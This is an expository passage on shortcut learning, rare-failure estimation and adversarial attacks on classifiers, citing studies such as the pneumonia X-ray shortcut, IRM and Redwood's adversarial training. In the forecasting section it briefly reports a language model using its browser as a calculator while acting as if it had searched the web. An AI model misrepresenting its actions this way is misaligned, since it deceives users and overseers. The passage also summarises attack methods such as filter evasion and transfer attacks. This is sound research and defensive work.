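Sagawa and colleagues built the shortcut into Waterbirds, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one in ordinary medical data. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners used on inpatients, and the two institutions also labelled their X-rays differently. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on a test set that combines the two sources.

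A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one, and in those tests the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. On X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Networks trained at a single hospital scored slightly lower there, at 0.725 and 0.756, but the differences are uncertain because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on both hospitals had learned something about pneumonia, but much less than its combined score suggested.

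Zech and colleagues showed the harm more clearly in a controlled experiment. They trained networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the networks scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The shortcut raised scores at the hospitals that supplied the training data and lowered them in Indiana.

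Part of this shortcut was easy to see. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the token's look differs between hospitals. But a network trained to recognise the hospital, which was right for 99.95% of NIH X-rays, could do this without the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Like the signal for race in X-rays, the signal for the hospital extends over most of the image. Zech and colleagues suspect it comes from subtle differences in how each site captures, processes and compresses its images.

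### Why the shortcut comes first

One might blame these failures on too few exceptions in the training set. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that the same thing can happen when the network sees fresh examples at every step and so can't memorise them. Their input is a list of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

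$$y = -x_1x_2,$$

which is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they match. This rule is the exclusive-or function, or XOR. The third number, $x_3$, is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

A two-layer ReLU network can compute XOR exactly with four hidden units, so it can classify every example correctly without the shortcut, and with a lower expected loss than if it relied on it. But neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ alone correlates with the label, since $\mathbb{E}[yx_1] = \mathbb{E}[yx_2] = 0$, while the shortcut $x_3$ has $\mathbb{E}[yx_3] = 1-2\lambda$, or 0.9 if 5% of the examples are exceptions. This is an example of the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues studied.

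LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training by SGD into phases. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, up to constant factors:

1. For a time of $\sqrt{\log d / d}$, the units fall into line. Each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, so every unit pushes the answer towards the class that $x_3$ indicates.
2. For a time of $\log\log d$, the weights on $x_3$ grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow exponentially too, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly $\sqrt d$. By the end, the network's answer is simply $x_3$ on almost every input.
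3. For the rest of training, about $\log d/\log\log d + \log(1/w_0)$ where $w_0$ is the starting length of each unit's weights, the shortcut grows more slowly and XOR hardly grows at all.

The slowdown follows from the logistic loss, under which an example pushes less the more confidently the network gets it right. Let $\gamma$ be the typical size of the network's score. An example whose shortcut is right raises the weight on $x_3$ with a force of $\sigma(-\gamma)$, and an exception lowers it with a force of $\sigma(\gamma)$. Weighted by how common each kind is, the net force is

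$$(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(-\gamma) - \lambda\,\sigma(\gamma) = 1-\lambda-\sigma(\gamma).$$

It reaches zero when $\sigma(\gamma) = 1-\lambda$, which means that the network gives the shortcut's class a probability equal to the fraction of examples where the shortcut holds. If 5% of examples are exceptions, that probability is 95%.

The shortcut suppresses the real feature in the same way. Once the network labels most examples correctly and confidently, those examples barely change any weights, including the ones that would compute XOR. Each exception still has a large effect, but there are few of them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, if $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\log d$ as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong. This happens even after about as much training as would be enough to learn XOR without the shortcut.

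With more exceptions, the outcome changes. The weight on $x_3$ overshoots its resting point and shrinks again, which gives XOR an opening. In simulations with 100 inputs, several hidden units picked up XOR at around step 500 while others kept the shortcut. For a simplified network with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weights then grow at a rate of

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

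The rate is about 0.28 when the shortcut fails on 5% of examples and 0.014 when it fails on 0.1%, so XOR takes roughly twenty times as long to overtake the shortcut in the second case. This has not been proved for a full network.

### A tag that triggers a web search

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high average reward, can produce shortcuts in decisions that nobody scores. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which code helps. In each run, they added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and rewarded the agent only for correct final answers. Then they added the same cue to mathematics problems.

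One cue was a tag that looked like a reference to a web index. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the agent used web search on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. On harder problems, the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. An agent that had trained without the tag used search on only 1.5% of the tagged GSM8K problems, so the tag's wording alone doesn't explain the extra searches.

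Accuracy on GSM8K was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), because an agent can ignore a useless search result and still answer correctly. Someone who checked only the answers would probably have missed the shortcut.

Putting cues that suggested programming on the mathematics problems in training did not make agents run needless code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how well the agent had learned each task. Its accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on the mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. The meaning of the cues also mattered, since programming cues placed on the factual questions, which the agent did learn, raised its use of search by at most 3.5 points. The link between competence and shortcuts is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs wider testing because the experiments used only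 two tools and a small artificial training set.

The researchers removed the shortcut by changing the reward. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for every unnecessary one. The cues then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. The judge needed no information about the cue, but the researchers had to know that tool choice was the decision to check.

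### Keeping only what holds in every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes a similar approach to classification. Nobody has to name the shortcut. The training data must instead come from several environments, such as different hospitals or websites, and the method penalises predictions whose reliability differs between them. With $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ for the classifier's score, the practical version minimises

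$$\sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi) + \beta\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1} R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The number $w$ multiplies every score and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether an environment's loss would fall if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down, and $\beta$ sets how much weight this gets.

If a shortcut matches the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in another of equal size, it is right 80% of the time on the pooled data, so ERM gives it log-odds of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. That is too high for the first environment, where the best value is 0.85, and too low for the second, where it is 2.20. The gradient is therefore nonzero in both environments, and the penalty pushes the classifier away from the shortcut. A cue that is right 80% of the time in both environments incurs no penalty, although ERM gives it the same log-odds.

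Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested this on text. They planted shortcuts in three datasets in three ways. In one, the label determined an inserted word. In another, a hidden factor influenced both the label and the word. In the last, they kept more of the texts in which an existing feature agreed with the label. The test data reversed the shortcut. For reviews of books on Amazon, which the classifier had to sort into helpful and unhelpful, the accuracies were:

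| Source of the shortcut | ERM, familiar data | ERM, reversed shortcut | IRM, familiar data | IRM, reversed shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label determines a word | 81.4% | 11.7% | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| Hidden common factor | 86.9% | 50.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Selection of texts | 84.3% | 54.4% | 78.8% | 72.1% |

Across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, IRM lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on familiar data and gained 6.9 to 58.1 points on reversed data. It also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in online biographies, though the researchers resampled the data to control its strength. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy after the reversal was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy was 8.4% with ERM and only 47.1% with IRM, perhaps because their biographies are otherwise so similar.

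Some shortcuts are harder to discard because they have a meaning of their own. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "Morgan Freeman" into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" into negative ones. With ERM, accuracy fell from 75.9% on unmodified reviews to 57.4% when the names were paired with the opposite sentiment. With a strong IRM penalty, accuracy fell less, from 71.6% to 67.1%, but it was lower than ERM's on the unmodified reviews.

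These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers varied the shortcut's strength between environments and trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. When the shortcut's strength doesn't vary, the penalty can't detect it. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks with naturally occurring shifts in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM, and warn that large networks may satisfy the penalty without generalising any better. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found that similar methods in medicine beat ERM significantly only when the spurious correlation was extreme, and even then did much worse than a model trained without the shortcut.

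### Cues that nobody can name

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so somebody must already know which cue to watch. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) distinguishes it from methods that use group labels only on a validation set, to choose settings, and from methods that use no group labels. Just Train Twice uses group labels only for validation. It trains a network, finds the examples the network gets wrong, and trains again, giving those examples more weight.

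*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much group labels help when choosing settings. Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds with these labels, but reached 71.2% without them, barely above the 69.1% of ERM in the same comparison. On CelebA, it fell from 81.1% to 48.3% without the labels, below ERM's 57.6%.

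Their own method does much better without group labels, reaching 90.1% on Waterbirds. It looks for the directions in a trained network's internal features along which the network's least confident answers vary most, and corrects the output only along those directions. This works if the failures appear in the available data and concentrate in a few directions, as they do when one strong background cue causes them. Failures caused by thousands of weak cues may not meet that condition.

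Exceptions in the data matter as much as labels. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removed all 240 images with unusual backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set, and the worst-group accuracy of group DRO fell from 82.2% to 27.6%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% even when every training image has the usual background. But its method is designed to make a model's internal features insensitive to backgrounds, so the cue was already known.

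Each additional two-valued cue doubles the number of groups, leaving fewer training examples in each. With two classes, one cue makes four groups and ten cues make 2,048, which would leave Waterbirds with about two training images per group. Leaving a group out can also make the model worse on that group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either ERM's solution is already optimal for the remaining groups or some group DRO solution does worse than ERM on the omitted one. With two groups, ERM's model already has the lowest average loss, so any model that does better on the known group must do worse on the omitted one.

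*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that shortcuts are hard to spot on familiar test data and that researchers often discover them by chance or intuition. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from inpatient ones without error. Zech and colleagues learned one reason only when they looked through the images and saw that the emergency department's scanners stored them with inverted colours.

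IRM doesn't require anyone to name the spurious feature, but it can't reject a feature that is equally reliable in every training environment. This includes the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues when they predict the label consistently across environments, so a method that removes spurious features may leave non-robust ones in place.

### When familiar and new accuracy rise together

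*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that, for many changes of data, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicts its accuracy on the changed data. One might not expect this if networks relied mainly on patterns that break in new settings. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and measured each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted test sets. They transformed both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and fitted a straight line. The line explained 99.5% of the variation between models for CIFAR-10.1, 99.6% for a new version of the ImageNet test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years.

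The models were still less accurate on the new data, but the drop was predictable, and a model that did better on familiar pictures almost always did better on the new ones too. Changing the architecture, the amount of training data or the length of training shifted both accuracies but rarely changed the relationship between them. For shifts like these, lowering the average error is a good way to improve accuracy on new data, which is strong evidence that much of what ERM learns is useful outside the training distribution.

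One exception to this pattern resembles the pneumonia study. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues attribute most of the shift to differences in staining and imaging. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. The methods failed on subgroups defined by strong spurious correlations but worked reasonably well on subgroups without them.

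A straight line also doesn't show that models avoid shortcuts. Models trained on the same data with the same objective may rely on the same shortcuts to a similar degree, so their accuracy would fall in a regular way. Among the three ERM networks in the Waterbirds table, worst-group accuracy rises with average accuracy. The best group DRO network has a lower average accuracy than any of them, 93.5%, but does far better on its worst group. The ERM networks on CelebA don't follow this trend as closely, but group DRO still more than doubled worst-group accuracy in two of the three regimes while average accuracy fell by less than three points.

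## Why average loss says little about rare, costly inputs

Training on worst-group risk worked on the Waterbirds dataset because even the rarest group had some training images and someone had labelled them. Many inputs on which a mistake would do serious harm are thousands of times rarer than that group, so a typical training or test set contains none of them.

### What one input in a million is worth

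Split the data distribution into one rare type of input, with frequency $q$, and everything else. The expected loss is then

$$R(\theta) = q\,R_{\text{rare}}(\theta) + (1-q)\,R_{\text{rest}}(\theta).$$

If rare inputs make up a fraction $q$ of one in a million and a classifier gets all of them wrong, its accuracy drops by 0.0001 percentage points. The drop is the same whether an error mislabels a holiday photograph or sends a car into a pedestrian, because the formula has no term for harm.

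The rare type's contribution to the gradient is also multiplied by $q$. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of about 1 in 22,000 on the rare type, which is a cross-entropy loss of 10. Those inputs add 0.00001 to the expected loss. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.951 on all other inputs would lower the expected loss by about 0.001, which is about a hundred times as much as completely fixing the rare failure would.

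A large network might do well on both common and rare inputs, but only if it sees examples of the rare ones. If a rare input appears about once in a million pictures, a training set of 50,000, the size of CIFAR-10's, has about a 5% chance of containing even one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) argues that training on average loss leaves language models prone to highly undesirable outputs on a small share of inputs.

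Even rare failures happen often when models are heavily used. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*). At one billion queries a day, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query happens about a thousand times a day.

### Weighting errors by their cost

An obvious remedy is to multiply each loss by the harm that an error would do. If $c(x,y)$ is the cost of an error on an input, and all inputs of type $t$ have the same cost $c_t$, the objective becomes

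$$R_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\,L(\theta,x,y)\big] = \sum_t q_t\,c_t\,R_t(\theta).$$

If we weight errors by the harm they do, a type of input that occurs once in a million matters about as much as all other inputs combined when its errors are a million times as harmful. But this weight multiplies a tiny frequency by a huge harm, so a tenfold mistake in estimating either changes the weight tenfold.

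Developers seldom know how often each kind of input will occur. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to an operational profile, which gives the frequency of each task. Nobody has an accurate profile for a product before its release, and the profile changes as people find new uses. Harm is even harder to estimate because it often depends on facts outside the input. A question about the maximum dose of a drug may come from a nurse or from someone planning an overdose. Developers also can't estimate the harm from a failure they haven't thought of.

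In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an AI agent's safety as one minus the product of the probability that it breaks a rule and the average severity when it does. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation (1) in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks. Even a disastrous violation can count at most four times as much as a minor one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide rare catastrophes.

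Even correct weights on the loss can't make up for missing examples. A type of input that occurs once in a million will be missing from 37% of training sets of a million examples, and will appear at least twice in 26% of them. If it is missing, there is no loss for its weight to multiply. In a training set where it appears twice, it counts for double its true frequency, and the network may memorise the two examples.

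### How many tests a small failure rate needs

Testing runs into the same shortage of examples. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, it passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give such a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

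A tester who sees no failure in 10,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or 4.7 million if one failure occurs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would require a single aircraft to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error.

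The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester recognises every failure, and it gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about ten million trials to measure a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size. When the rate is far below $1/n$, a test of $n$ trials almost always shows zero failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that such a result can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

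### From rare errors to nearby ones

For image classifiers, errors that are rare under random noise also indicate how close an adversarial example may be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a picture at distance $d$ from a flat decision boundary and add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The error rate $\mu$ is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, which gives

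$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

At an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about $2.3\sigma$ away. The noise itself is much longer, because it has a component in each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Its typical length is $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, or about $55\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, if random changes of length about 5.5 cause an error once in a hundred tries, then there is an error at a distance of about 0.23.

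Making errors under noise much rarer moves the boundary surprisingly little:

| Error rate under noise | Distance to the nearest error | Typical noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $1.3\sigma$ | 43 |
| 1 in 100 | $2.3\sigma$ | 24 |
| 1 in a million | $4.8\sigma$ | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.0\sigma$ | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a million only doubles the distance that an attacker must cover.

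The calculation assumes a flat boundary, noise that is independent and equally strong in every value, and noisy pictures that keep their original labels. It also applies only to the error rate around one picture. A classifier that gets 1% of all noisy pictures wrong might fail on every noisy version of a few pictures and never on the rest. Putting 1% into the formula would then give the wrong distance for nearly every picture.

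Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for an error region of any shape, not only one with a flat boundary. By this theorem, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. It doesn't limit how far the unaltered picture is from an error.

Researchers tested the flat-boundary formula on real networks by finding the noise level that caused 1% errors on each test picture, then using PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ caused a panda to be labeled a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose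 any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted from the error rate for one wrong label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

### Training against failures that must not happen

Researchers at Redwood Research tried to train directly against rare, catastrophic failures. Their paper, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), defines a high-stakes setting as one with both an ordinary measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that should not happen even once. As a harmless stand-in, they had a language model continue short stories and treated any continuation that injured a character as a catastrophe. They trained a second model, a classifier, to block those continuations.

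The researchers trained the classifier on labelled story excerpts, attacked it in three rounds and added the successful attacks to its training data. In one round, contractors wrote attacks by hand. In another, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks. In the last, contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers also set a very cautious threshold, blocking anything the classifier scored above about 0.2%. This rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but raters found the stories that got through about as good as unfiltered ones.

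Contractors labelled 100,033 ordinary test excerpts, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so 100,000 labels were too few to tell whether the attacks had made the classifier more reliable on ordinary stories.

The difference appeared only when people searched for failures. Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. They could still fool the final classifier, but its failures tended to be less blatant.

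### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

More recent work tries to learn about rare behaviour without running millions of tests. OpenAI's approach makes the tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

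The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the rates span a wide range and many hardly change between models. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. The worst forecast was for how often the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000, about 21 times the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also acknowledge that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

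In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate beyond the size of the test. For each test query, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. They convert $p$ to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score among $n$ queries should rise roughly in proportion to $\ln n$. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is about 1.7%.

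Jones and colleagues tested this with queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. For the worst query, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, not of any harmful answer. The queries in the test and the simulated deployment also came from the same source, and the forecasts could fail on new kinds of query.

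Another approach, importance sampling, deliberately makes failures more frequent and then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each harmful one by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe version. They estimated probabilities near $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples per query. But rewording a query, even without trying to trick the model, could greatly change the estimate. For one query to the model Phi-4, it rose from $5\times10^{-12}$ to 0.0015 with the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when someone else words the query differently.

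Kim and colleagues applied the same correction to the choice of inputs. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered around particular values. In one problem, 82% of the errors by a version of gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. Their method learns to test such values more often, and in the best case it needed 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. The error rates they measured were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, short of the "five nines" (99.999%) in the paper's title. The method has to find some failures before it can concentrate on them, and they left out cases with too few failures to study.

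If failures are too rare to find directly, a sampler can approach them in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) keeps the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth, six stages reach responses with a probability of one in a million. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long responses. However, random vectors determined the prompts, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies a similar method within a response, devoting more samples to unfinished answers that seem likely to end badly.

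Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating the probability of rare events in very small language models, using events with known probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Their own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method that tends to overestimate did better. So even the choice of estimation method depends on how much worse underestimates are than overestimates, which is seldom known.

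*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method for calculating a network's average output from its parameters, without sampling. This might eventually make it practical to train on losses dominated by rare events, but so far the method applies only to wide networks with random, untrained parameters.

### Whether better models fail less often on rare inputs

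This problem may not matter much if rare failures disappear as models improve. A more capable model may handle an unusual request correctly by inferring what the person wants, even if its training data contained nothing similar. Accuracy on new data also closely tracks accuracy on familiar data, which suggests that progress on ordinary inputs extends beyond them.

Some evidence supports this. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest broke rules markedly less often in simulated customer service. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, once with the most likely answer and then with 10,000 random samples per request:

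| Model | Harmful most likely answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Apart from one tie, the models rank in the same order in both columns, so those that failed less in the ordinary test also did better in the tail. But Olmo-3-7B, which answered only one request harmfully in the ordinary test, gave at least one harmful answer to more than fifty requests with repeated sampling. Some of these may be mistakes by the automated judge, since one false alarm in 10,000 is enough to add a request to the last column.

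Other results show less progress. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability over the two years, and smaller models were often at least as consistent from run to run as larger ones. Their safety result comes from 26 customer-service tasks, with five ordinary runs of each. Even with no violations in 130 independent runs, the true violation rate could still be 2.3%, and repeated runs of the same task are not independent. At OpenAI, GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, and the calculator behaviour first appeared in a newer model, GPT-5.1.

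The evidence therefore supports modest optimism, since better models often have lower rates of known failures, but it doesn't show that the rates fall fast enough. If a new model fails a tenth as often but people use it ten times as much, the number of failures stays the same. An attacker who finds a one-in-a-million input that causes a failure can also submit it every time.

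## What an attacker gains from weak features

By testing a classifier on held-out data, a developer can estimate how often it errs on inputs that nobody chose to make it err. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of the inputs come from an attacker whose attempts succeed with probability $s$, and that the error rate on all other inputs is $e$. The overall error rate is

$$(1-a)\,e + a\,s,$$

and the test measures only $e$. For the standard CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues, $e$ is 4.75% and, against an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, $s$ is 100%. If one picture in a hundred comes from an attacker, the overall error rate rises from 4.75% to 5.7%. Somebody who watches only the average might put that down to a bad week, although every attack has worked. The attacker also picks the pictures on which an error pays, so the extra errors probably do more harm than the others.

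Lowering $e$ doesn't necessarily lower $s$, because the attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the average of the weak features withstands random changes almost perfectly but fails against a coordinated shift of the same size.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues for studying attackers even where nobody expects one, because if someone trying hard to make a model fail can't do it, the model is very unlikely to fail by chance. A successful attack, however, proves only that a bad input exists, not that anyone would meet it by accident.

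### Working without the target's weights

An attacker who can't see the target's parameters can develop an attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. This works to the extent that the two networks have learned the same fragile patterns and store them in similar ways.

Researchers disagree about how well these attacks work in practice. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge, and concludes that laboratory results greatly overstate the danger. That seems right for a single attempt. But a spammer who can send five versions of a message and see which one arrives needs only one success. If the attempts were independent, a 33% success rate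 would give an 86% chance of at least one success in five. Real attempts against the same target are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but limiting the number of attempts is clearly worthwhile.

### What a human reviewer sees

A person who looks at an altered picture of a cat still sees a cat, so an organisation could catch the error by having people label every picture, but then it would not need the classifier. More often, people check only the inputs that the classifier flags or labels with low confidence, and an attack can produce a wrong label with high confidence. In one of Carlini's examples, a network correctly labels a picture "tabby cat" with 88% confidence, then labels it "guacamole" with 99% confidence after an imperceptible change. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would be more likely to pass the altered picture than the original.

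Asking reviewers to look for signs of tampering doesn't help, because the attacker keeps each change too small to see. It does help to have people label a random sample of inputs without seeing the classifier's answers. Comparing their labels with the classifier's answers will show that it got some inputs wrong, though not why, and only if attacks are common enough to turn up in the sample.

### Malware, spam and a tax office

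Raff and colleagues reviewed eight cases that researchers often cite as real-world attacks. One concerns the antivirus company Cylance, whose product combined a learned malware detector with a list meant to prevent false alarms about harmless programs. Researchers worked out the list's contents from the product. When they added text from the list to malicious files, the detector rated the files harmless. Raff and colleagues point out that these researchers had rediscovered the attack on spam filters that Lowd and Meek described in 2005, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail.

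Anyone who opened the file could find the text added in the Cylance attack, though few people read program files, so the feature wasn't imperceptible in the way that features of photographs can be. The attack resembles the earlier examples because it exploited an association in the data. Certain text went with harmless programs, but only until somebody had a reason to add it to malicious ones.

In another case, researchers evaded a spam filter from the company Proofpoint. The product left information about its assessments in the emails it handled. The researchers used this information to build a copy of the filter, attacked the copy, and then used the same attack on the original. Raff and colleagues rate the risk as low because Proofpoint's system had other layers of detection that the attack didn't affect.

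Researchers reported both weaknesses to the companies, and Raff and colleagues don't count either as a confirmed criminal attack. In the case with a large criminal gain, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's facial recognition, then obtained $77 million with false invoices. They impersonated people, which is cruder than making small changes to a picture, and the fakes might have fooled a clerk too.

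The attacks on this list that cost the most money didn't depend on patterns people can't see. This is some evidence that attackers have easier methods, but only weak evidence that they don't use subtle ones, because victims are less likely to notice subtle attacks.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

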